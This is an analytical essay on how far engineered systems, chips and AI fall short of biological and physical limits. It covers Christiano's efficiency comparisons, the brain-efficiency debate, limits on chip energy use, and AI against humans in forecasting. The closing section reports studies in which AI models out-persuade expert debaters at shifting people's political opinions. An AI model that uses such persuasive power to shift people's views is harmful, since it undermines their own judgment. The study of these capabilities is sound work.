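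The computer scientist Paul Christiano compared engineered devices with biological ones on several tasks to see whether human engineering falls short of evolution by a similar factor each time. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, drew on his comparisons in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). The report uses the brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

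Christiano asked how much energy or mass each device needs to reach a given level of performance. For manufacturing, he converted the price of a device into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour and compared the result with the energy needed to grow the corresponding tissue. The table gives his summary figures, rounded to powers of ten.

| Task | Measure | Engineered device compared with evolved one |
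|---|---|---|
| Cleaning blood | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Pumping blood | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Capturing sunlight | Efficiency | 10 times better |
| Capturing sunlight | Time to repay its own cost | 10,000 times worse |
| Storing chemical energy | Time to repay its own cost | 100 times worse |
| Detecting light | Performance for a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
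| Moving around | Energy use | 100 times worse |

He concluded that human devices are typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than their biological counterparts, and that manufacturing adds a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He was surprised that the gap was so small and so consistent. He also estimated that a 2017 graphics chip was 10 to 100 times less energy-efficient than the brain.

The individual estimates are very rough. For example, the figure for a kidney machine, about 170 watts, is its power use averaged over the week. The figure for kidneys, 0.5 watts, is a guess based on their share of the body's mass, about 0.5%. But kidneys use roughly 8% of a resting body's energy, or about 6 watts, so the machine would use nearly 30 times as much energy as the kidneys, instead of over 300. The machine also does only part of their work, since kidneys filter blood all day and make hormones.

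The solar figure uses price as a stand-in for energy. At a dollar per watt, a panel costs as much as the electricity it would generate in about 4,000 days. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, which gives the ratio of roughly 10,000. But much of the panel's price covers labour and other non-energy costs. In many places, a panel generates as much energy as was used to make it in about a year, so by that measure it is closer to 700 times slower than the plant. Christiano acknowledged that his conversion could favour evolution by up to a factor of ten.

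Other entries in the table don't match his own estimates. The table gives a factor of 100 for storing energy, but he estimated that equipment for making liquid methane takes 20,000 hours to repay its cost and a liver takes 12, a factor of about 1,700. His figure for detecting light seems at odds with the detectors and telescopes that outperform the eye because he compared the eye with ordinary cameras and counted the power they use. Those more sensitive instruments need refrigeration or a very large mirror.

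The gap also changes over time. By his estimates, computers became about a thousand times more energy-efficient between 2000 and the date of his comparison, while the performance of digital cameras rose by a factor of 10 to 100 after the early 1990s. Technologies that improve at such different rates can't all stay equally far behind evolution, so a similar gap across several tasks at one date could be a coincidence, especially with so few examples. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* describes a plan to study more cases but gives no results.

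Cotra allowed for a smaller gap than the one Christiano considers typical. Her central estimate was that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations per second, and that a transformative AI model would need ten times as many. She describes the tenfold increase as a modest adjustment based on how sophisticated AI designs seemed in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* says her report gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, and that Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner.

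Yudkowsky gets a very different impression from comparing biology with engineering. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than any bird can, at more than ten times the speed, and that transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. Both impressions can be right, because Christiano compares the resources needed for each unit of performance, while the supplement compares the best performance achieved with any amount of resources. A jumbo jet, for example, can carry far more than any bird but would be an inefficient way to move a light object a short distance.

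### Are proteins needlessly weak?

Yudkowsky argues that biology falls far short of what chemistry allows, partly because it builds with proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids. Strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, hold the chain together, but its folded shape depends mostly on much weaker forces between parts of the chain, which Yudkowsky compares to static cling. In a reply to the forum post *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, he put the bonds in diamond at hundreds of kilojoules per mole, about a hundred times stronger than the forces that determine how strong proteins are.

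The supplement gives three reasons why evolution seldom produced anything stronger. First, selection can improve only so many traits at once, and a new mutation needs hundreds of generations to spread. Second, every new design starts as a copying error in an old one. A nerve in the giraffe's neck, for example, runs from the brain down to the heart and back up to the throat, a loop of about fifteen feet, because it took that path in fish, which have no neck. Third, a change that needs several mutations together rarely gets started. If five genes each occur in 10% of a population and help only in combination, just one organism in 100,000 will have all five.

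On this account, weak folding also makes proteins easier to evolve. Changing one amino acid often produces a protein that still works, but slightly differently, while changing one atom in a rigid crystal would usually do nothing useful. Strong materials such as bone and wood exist in nature, but the supplement treats them as rare special cases.

Several chemists and biologists objected to the static cling analogy. skillissuer, a forum user who claims to be an organic chemist, agreed that weak forces keep many proteins in shape but pointed out that load-bearing proteins, such as collagen in tendons and keratin in hair, have covalent strands running their whole length. Lignin, which stiffens wood, has covalent links between its chains, and Yudkowsky withdrew one of his phrases because of it. A commenter on another copy of the post thought that the way parts of a protein attract or avoid water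 matters more to its function than the force Yudkowsky named. A protein engineer in the discussion still found the analogy useful, because weak forces do determine much of how proteins behave.

Spider silk, a protein nearly as strong as high-tensile steel, supports the objectors on one point, that protein can be strong when its chains lie along the direction of the pull. Silk is also much tougher than steel because its chains can uncoil. Yudkowsky's side is right that a regular network of covalent bonds, such as a nanotube, can be far stronger still. The If Anyone Builds It supplement itself says that a bond in wood is about as strong as one in diamond. Diamond is stronger mainly because it has more of these bonds in a regular pattern.

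Another objection is that weak bonds are useful. At body temperature, a random jolt has about a 1 in 50 chance of carrying 10 kilojoules per mole, enough to break a typical weak bond. The chance of it carrying the 300 needed to break a covalent bond is about 1 in 10^50. Because weak bonds break so easily, a protein chain can change shape many times, undoing wrong folds, until it reaches the right one, and an enzyme can flex as it works. A protein that heat has unfolded can often fold again once it cools. Diamond can't do any of this, and it is so stiff and brittle that a diamond skeleton might shatter under a blow that bone would survive.

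The supplement acknowledges that strength involves trade-offs but says that evolution is nowhere near the best possible compromise. It cites Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or sapphire tank one micrometre wide that holds gas at 1,000 atmospheres. By Freitas's calculations, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume as a real blood cell. He also considered how the artificial cell would get energy from glucose and whether it would settle out of the blood.

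Nobody has built such a cell or knows how to. Factories make diamond at enormous pressure or from hot gas, and neither method can place atoms one by one to form valves, pumps and a tank. Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) proposed machines that would put each atom where the design calls for it, including a gear of about 3,500 atoms. The supplement suggests reaching that stage by having ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, make tools that then assemble stronger materials. It argues that evolution would be unlikely to find this route, because a tool for placing atoms is useless until it is complete.

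The disagreement is therefore more about whether anyone can make complicated machines out of stronger materials than about whether such materials can exist. Freitas's figure is a theoretical estimate of the room for improvement, and no experiment has tested it, though experiments have tested the strength of nanotubes. The best evidence that cheap, self-copying machines are possible still comes from living cells. Algae can double in number in less than a day using sunlight, water, air and a few minerals, while no factory can copy itself nearly as quickly from such simple inputs.

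## The brain and the computer compared with the limits of computation

Physics also limits how little energy a computation can use. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information always gives off heat. Before an erasure, a memory cell may hold 0 or 1. Afterwards it holds 0 whatever it held before, so the computer has half as many possible states. By the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible states of the computer and its surroundings together can't fall. The surroundings must therefore gain states, and they do so by absorbing heat. The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit can give off:

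energy per bit = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, kT is 4.3 × 10^−21 joules. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the limit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit. The brain uses about 20 watts, which would pay for nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

The limit applies only to steps that lose information. Swapping every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 requires no minimum energy, because one can swap them back. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only the sum turns 16 bits into about 8, so it requires at least about eight times the limit for one bit.

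### How much computing the brain does

There is no agreed definition of one operation in a brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) therefore asked how many operations per second a computer would need to do everything the brain does. His unit is the floating point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers.

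His main method is to count signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each receives a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. Reproducing the effect of one signal might take between 1 and 100 operations. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 10^13 operations a second, and multiplying the highest gives 10^17.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. As a check, he considered a program that recognises images roughly as well as people do, using 10^9 operations per image. People recognise about ten images a second. If recognising them takes 1% of the visual cortex, and fully matching people would take 100 times as many operations, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 to 10^16 operations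 per second. He warns that he more or less made up both assumptions.

The brain has less room for improvement than the seven-million-fold gap between 7 × 10^21 erasures and 10^15 operations a second suggests, because a standard operation erases more than one bit. According to Carlsmith, 20 watts at the Landauer limit would allow about 10^21 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or only 10^19 if each erased as many bits as today's multiplier circuits do. The possible improvement would then be a factor of a million or ten thousand.

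Some computations need many operations but no erasures. Factoring the product of two primes, for example, can take an enormous number of steps, but it loses no information because no other pair of primes has the same product. There is therefore no fixed ratio of operations to erasures.

Estimating computing power by counting parts can also mislead. The V100, an Nvidia chip, has about 20 billion transistors and runs at a billion cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 operations a second, 200,000 times too many. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computing in the same way, or underestimate it if synapses do more than the models assume.

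### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that the brain was about a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell disagreed in a 2022 LessWrong post, *Brain Efficiency*, arguing that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a machine of its size. If Cannell is right, AI hardware that matches the brain will have little left to gain, whereas Yudkowsky's estimate would leave room for about a millionfold improvement.

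According to Cannell, a bit that holds only the Landauer minimum energy is useless because thermal noise sets it wrong about half the time. By his figures, a bit with five times that energy still fails one time in a hundred, and reliable computing takes about fifty times the minimum.

He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that each tile uses the energy of a reliable bit to pass the signal to the next. Sending a bit one millimetre would then take about 100 femtojoules (10^−13 joules), close to what wires in chips use. Sending ten bits a second along all the brain's wiring would take about 1 watt.

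Cannell assumes that a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, and that the number of ions crossing a membrane represents the result. Chance makes that number fluctuate by roughly its square root. With 100,000 ions, the fluctuation is about 300, or 0.3%, which is just small enough to distinguish the 256 levels of an 8-bit number. Moving that many ions at the brain's low voltage takes between 0.1 and 1 watt for all the synapses together. Including the wiring raises the minimum to as much as 2 watts, while Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses 10 watts.

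A smaller brain would need shorter wires, and he thinks the brain could in principle be 10 to 100 times narrower. But a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would have to get rid of 100 times as much heat through each square centimetre of its surface. He also explains the brain's slowness by its limited power. Even at the brain's voltage, electronic circuits could switch a thousand times faster than neurons, but a brain that ran a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts. With only 10 watts available, he argues, a learning machine does better with a huge, slow memory than with a small, fast one.

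### Replies on wires, noise and reversible computing

The part about wires fared worst. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a contest for technical arguments about the post, with prizes Cannell helped pay for. One winner, the physicist Steven Byrnes, considered a chip wire a tenth of a millimetre long. If the voltage at one end takes a tenth of a nanosecond to rise, it rises along the whole wire at almost the same time. The tiles therefore never hold different bits, so no bit has to be copied from one tile to the next or erased.

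Another entry gave a counterexample. When a 1-watt signal passes through 100 metres of a certain coaxial cable, about 0.9 watts turn into heat, but the output could still carry up to 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the lowest figure Cannell allowed. Such cables are too big for a brain or chip, but the example shows that physics doesn't require losses as high as his figure.

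Cannell's bound may match real chips by coincidence. To send a bit, a chip charges a wire to the signal's voltage, V. This takes ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance, its capacity to store charge. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, report that C has stayed at about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre for years. At 1 volt, the formula gives 100 femtojoules per millimetre, the same as Cannell's tiles, but at 0.1 volts it gives 1 femtojoule and the tiles give 10.

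The forum user DaemonicSigil made a more general objection in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, so there is no minimum energy for moving information. Reliability doesn't have to use much energy either, because a machine can recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place and dissipate only the Landauer minimum when it erases the bit. Cannell answered that conventional chips and brains turn all of that energy into heat. Ho and colleagues assume the same about chips, and also think a reliable transistor needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum. Cannell's point about noise therefore still holds for the kinds of machines people build now.

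DaemonicSigil also saw no reason to multiply with ions. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes about 5 × 10^−20 joules, some 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure for a synapse. But no known conventional circuit erases so few bits. Even a lean 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and Ho and colleagues estimate that at least 30 of them switch in each operation. Their central estimate for the best possible conventional chip implies roughly 9 × 10^−16 joules for an 8-bit operation, which is close to Cannell's figure. Both numbers could be wrong by a factor of five or more, but they suggest that conventional electronics can't do a synapse's job with far less energy than a synapse needs.

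A reversible computer could, by keeping all its intermediate results, copying out the answer, and then running the computation backward to clear its memory without erasing anything. Carlsmith reports that in principle this allows arbitrarily complicated computations with very few erasures, though some researchers dispute it. Cannell agreed that reversible machines might eventually beat the brain and that he should have written "limits for conventional computation", but added that hardly anyone was working on them. DaemonicSigil replies to this kind of argument that a forecast of what inventors won't manage is much weaker than a law of thermodynamics.

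Cannell still has a plausible claim about engineering. A slow machine with a large memory makes sense on 10 or 20 watts, and a conventional machine using the same power may not do much better. But a data centre has pumps and fans to cool it and a power station to supply it, so its designers don't have to accept the brain's size, heat or speed. The contest's organiser, who described himself as a layman, had given a talk in support of Cannell's view but became much more sceptical after reading the entries.

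### The gain left in conventional chips

Moving data now often takes more energy than doing arithmetic. Ho and colleagues list typical figures for 2023 chips. The last column divides each figure by the Landauer limit at room temperature.

| Step | Energy in femtojoules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| One operation on 16-bit numbers | 150 | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 | 200 million |
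| Reading one bit from main memory | 5,000 | 1.7 billion |

Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes over 500 times as much energy as using it once. Chips save energy by using each number many times before fetching the next. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, drew 700 watts and performed about 10^15 operations a second, so each operation took about 700 femtojoules in total.

To estimate how far the energy per operation can fall, Ho and colleagues added up the energy for switching transistors and for charging wires. For the best possible chip working on 4-bit numbers, they assumed 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, each using 10 to 350 times the Landauer minimum. They also assumed one wire per switch, between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long, at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. In the middle of these ranges, the transistors and the wires each need about 5 × 10^−17 joules per operation. They then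 repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges, which gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule.

Multiplying numbers with four times as many digits takes about sixteen times as much energy, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is about 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 achieved 1.4 × 10^12, so conventional chips in 2023 were about 200 times below the limit, give or take a factor of five. Their efficiency has lately doubled about every 2.7 years. If that pace continued, they would be about 100 times below the limit by 2026 and reach it around 2044, or between 2038 and 2050 given the uncertainty.

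The limit applies only to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and discard the energy used in each switch. A different design might exceed it, as with squeezed light in LIGO or layered solar cells.

The gain in energy efficiency would also lower the cost of computing modestly at current chip prices. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity, so free electricity would have saved its owner a tenth of the purchase price. Energy will largely determine the cost of computing only once chips become much cheaper.

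If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, it performs roughly 5 × 10^13 per joule. That is about 35 times as many as the H100, and about a sixth of the limit for conventional chips. But Carlsmith's range for the brain runs from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, which would put its efficiency anywhere from below the H100's to 17 times the limit for conventional chips. So even if we accept that limit, we can't yet say whether the brain is near it.

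### Speed, and ten bits a second

The difference in speed is much more certain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second. Signals in a computer travel at about half the speed of light, and its clock ticks around a billion times a second. Both of the computer's figures are about a million times higher than the brain's. Cannell points out that in both, a signal travels about 10 centimetres per tick, which is roughly the size of the machine.

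People take between a tenth of a second and a second to recognise a picture. A step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes between ten and a hundred steps, with many neurons working in parallel at each one. A computer that copied the same steps could in principle finish far sooner, but it would need enough memory as well as speed. Cannell estimated that a single graphics chip of 2021 could do the arithmetic of a brain-sized network in real time but held less than a thousandth of the network. A thousand such chips would hold the network and could run about a thousand copies of it at once, each at ordinary speed, rather than one copy a thousand times faster.

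Human behaviour is slower still. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that it conveys only about 10 bits a second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that they averaged over activities such as speaking, reading, typing, memorising digits and solving Rubik's cube. A very fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters a second. Shannon estimated that a letter of ordinary English carries only about one bit, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second.

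The idea that people process information at a steady rate dates back to at least the 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes Hick's 1952 finding that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of choices. Each doubling of the choices adds one bit, so going from two to four slows people down as much as going from four to eight. Fitts then found a similarly constant rate for reaching towards targets.

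Zheng and Meister contrast these 10 bits a second with the input to the senses. An eye has about 6 million cones, the cells for daylight vision, and each can signal about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total. The contrast exaggerates how much the brain discards, because neighbouring cones carry mostly the same information. According to *The restless brain*, only a million bits a second leave the retina, ten thousand reach the main input layer of the visual cortex, and we are aware of 100 or fewer.

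Another objection, from *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), is that the 10-bit rate counts only what changes the outcome of the task. For a typist, this includes which keys they press but not how hard they press them. Yet the typist's brain also has to hold the body upright and control the force of every finger. If the task were to reproduce those movements exactly, the rate would be higher. The figure therefore describes how fast people can deliver chosen results, and is a poor measure of how much their brains compute.

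A human output of 10 bits a second implies enormous room for improvement. Someone who kept up that rate for sixteen hours a day over eighty years would produce about 2 gigabytes, which a home internet connection can transfer in a few minutes. Better connections to the brain may not help much. Zheng and Meister suggested, half in jest, that typing through a brain implant with very many channels might one day be about as fast as making a phone call.

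### Forethought's estimate for AI

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, adds up the possible gains from better software, better chips and more chips. It measures them all in effective compute, which grows tenfold if new software gets the same result from a tenth of the computing. Forethought calls the estimates rough and leaves out limits set by people, such as regulation.

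| Source of gain | Estimated room for growth |
|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 |
| Chip technology, conventional | About 200 |
| Chip technology, at the Landauer limit | 10^6 |
| Chip production, with solar energy on Earth | 10^5 |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | 10^14 |

The first figure for chip technology is Ho and colleagues' result. For the second, Forethought assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so a joule would be enough for 3 × 10^19 operations, compared with about 10^13 in 2025. Nobody knows how to build a machine that efficient. The estimate counts about ten erasures for an operation that takes over a hundred transistor switches in a conventional chip, and it leaves out the energy used by wires.

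The production figures measure quantity, not efficiency. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the energy for AI chips about 300,000-fold. Collecting all the Sun's light in space would multiply that by another billion.

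Software has the largest figure except for a civilisation that captures the Sun's whole output, but its figure also has the weakest basis. Forethought assumes that everything a person learns in a lifetime takes 10^24 operations, or about 10^15 operations a second for thirty years. It projected that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29 operations. If a computation by the trained model were as useful as one by a brain, the model would have needed 100,000 times as much computing as the brain to learn. Forethought then multiplies this by a further 10^4 to 10^10, because better data and learning methods than the brain's should help, and takes the middle of the resulting range.

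Each of these steps could easily be off by a factor of a hundred or more. Using the ends of Carlsmith's range instead of 10^15 puts the first factor anywhere between 1,000 and 10 million. If the trained model's computations were more useful than a brain's, the gap would shrink. The final factor, which rests on judgement, is the most uncertain. No law of physics sets a minimum amount of computing for learning something, so the software figure is a guess at how wasteful current methods are, not a physical limit like the Landauer limit.

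### Why more computing isn't the same as better thinking

A large gain in hardware efficiency may improve play only a little in chess, and not at all in tic-tac-toe, which can already be played perfectly. A 200-fold gain would allow between seven and eight doublings of computing time for the same energy. Chess engines are estimated to gain 50 to 66 rating points per doubling, so this would add 380 to 500 points, or fewer if the gains shrink as draws become more common.

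Efficient hardware also doesn't imply efficient thinking. Carlsmith notes that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many nerve signals, while a computer does it in one operation. A brain could send each of those signals with the least energy physics allows and still be very bad at arithmetic. Cannell excludes such recent tasks from his claim and concedes that the brain is probably inefficient at them. He also excludes the methods people use to discover new theories, which may matter most to how far thinking could improve. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that hardware was the right place to start, and began instead with algorithms as capable as the brain's.

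A better method can outweigh any possible gain in hardware. Suppose a 20-watt computer at the Landauer limit could check one route of a travelling salesman problem for each bit it erased. It would try all the routes between 20 points in about nine microseconds. For 120 points, it would need about 10^174 seconds, while a good program on an ordinary computer needs a few seconds.

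## Forecasting, persuasion and text prediction, where the best possible score is unknown

A forecaster can reason perfectly and still be wrong, because the available information rarely determines what will happen. The lowest average error that any forecaster could achieve with that information is called the irreducible error, and usually nobody can calculate it.

### Why a small gap can be all the headroom there is

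Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 (0.3²) if it happens and 0.49 (0.7²) if it doesn't.

Suppose an event's probability is 0.7, given everything anyone could know about it. The best forecaster says 0.7 and expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.6 expects 0.22. In general, if p is the probability and f the forecast,

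expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error, and skill can reduce only the second. The forecaster who says 0.6 can improve the expected score by only 0.01. Someone who knows nothing and always says 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25, only 0.04 worse than the best possible forecast.

Gaps this small are hard to detect. On a single question, the difference between the two forecasters' scores typically varies by about 0.09, nine times the average difference. They would need to answer about 340 such questions before the better one's expected lead was twice its standard error.

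The irreducible error also depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose an obscure document is equally likely to move the probability from 0.7 to 0.9 or to 0.5. Someone who reads it can expect a score of 0.17 instead of 0.21. A forecaster who does better research can therefore beat one who makes perfect use of the usual sources.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will have little to gain in some important tasks, including forecasting and persuasion, because they think the irreducible error is high and people are already close to the limit. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations left room for programs to become much better than people.

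They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The word "meaningfully" makes the forecasting prediction hard to test. If people are nearly at the limit, an AI could remove all their remaining error and improve the score by only 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor could call that lead too small to matter, but it might matter to a bank that makes thousands of bets.

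Their companion guide came out in September 2025, before the AI results of 2026, and they don't seem to have published a reply to those results. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, counts the essay's claims about forecasting and persuasion among predictions that are already false or soon will be.

### AI against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. Regular forecasters therefore had plenty of room to improve, but the study doesn't show how much better superforecasters could have done.

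The Forecasting Research Institute compares superforecasters with AI systems on a test called ForecastBench. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, which already have a price or a crowd estimate for each question. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute expected them to match the superforecasters in late 2026.

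They seem to have done so a few months early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one between them would be common (p = 0.41). The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

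The superforecasters had made their forecasts two years earlier. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and had little chance to update. Experiments show that teams of forecasters do better than individuals. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasts, but its objection is relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which applies particularly to teams.

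Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems partly copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum user, tests this suspicion on ForecastBench's published data. It uses the benchmark's Brier Index, on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
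|---|---|
| The benchmark's own models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own models did hardly better without the price than someone who always said 50%, and when they were shown the price, they still did worse than if they had copied it. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close. The superforecasters had also seen the price, so the failure to beat it significantly was not limited to AI systems.

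The index's maximum of 100 doesn't show how much these scores could improve. If every question were like the example with a probability of 0.7, the best possible forecaster would score only about 54. Real market questions are easier, since half of them have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, but nobody knows the best possible score on them.

Market prices show how much new information can help. The models were given a price from ten days before the deadline for forecasts. On 3,175 questions, that price had an average Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.077 for the price on the deadline. Ten days of news therefore improved the score by about 0.008. On the 57 resolved market questions they answered, the superforecasters beat the deadline price by 0.017.

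### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs competitions in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In September 2026 an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers, and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Entrants scored best by getting close to the right answer early and staying there.

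Hindustan Times gives the placings but not the winning margin. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a few thousand dollars on his system, which beat four start-ups with more than $15 million in funding between them. A cheap system can therefore compete with the best, but luck may have helped. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that the Cup has about fifty questions. Reliably separating the two forecasters in the example above would take far more, 340, and with hundreds of entrants, some will do well by chance.

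The entrants also weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus runs a separate tournament that tests the prediction better, comparing AI systems with a team of ten chosen professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. Four of the professionals finished ahead of every AI system.

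A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the AI team was 20 points per question behind in the same comparison. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported a deficit of 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. The AI team caught up quickly and then stayed roughly level for one more season.

We would see this if people were already near the limit and AI had now reached it too, but also if AI systems were still improving and happened to be passing the human level in 2026. Only results from later seasons can show which explanation is right. If the AI team moves several points ahead and stays there, professionals must have had at least that much room to improve. If it remains level while its models keep improving in other ways, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation becomes more likely. No live result contradicts their prediction so far, because AI hasn't clearly outperformed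 trained teams.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen doubts that AI systems are close to their ceiling, because some of their faults look easy to fix, such as being unable to read certain web pages that people can. AI systems also do research that people rarely have time for. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. As with the obscure document in the earlier example, this kind of research can lower the irreducible error itself.

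AI forecasters' good results so far are mostly on ordinary short-term questions. The Cup covers four months, and no competent AI forecaster has existed long enough to build a multi-year record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts in the article still thought AI was worse at these than top superforecasters.

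How far ahead anyone can forecast also depends on the subject. Weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days. Physicists can estimate that limit from how fast small errors grow in weather models, but nobody has a comparable model of elections or wars.

### Changing people's opinions

Early evidence on AI persuasion seemed to support the idea of a low ceiling. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and several others published a comparison of single political messages written by 24 language models. Larger models wrote only slightly more persuasive messages than much smaller ones, and most of the difference came from staying coherent and on topic. Size hardly mattered among models that could already do both.

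Conversations gave a different result. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first released in June 2026 and later revised), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people in Britain chat online with either an AI or a human persuader. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

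The human persuaders had strong incentives. The best could win prizes of up to £1,000, and several groups also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policies themselves and averaged eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

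| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The leads in the table are large compared with the differences between groups of people. Choosing the best tenth of the 1,154 people who started the tournament raised the average effect by only 2.5 points. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain. People therefore fell well short of the best possible performance on this task.

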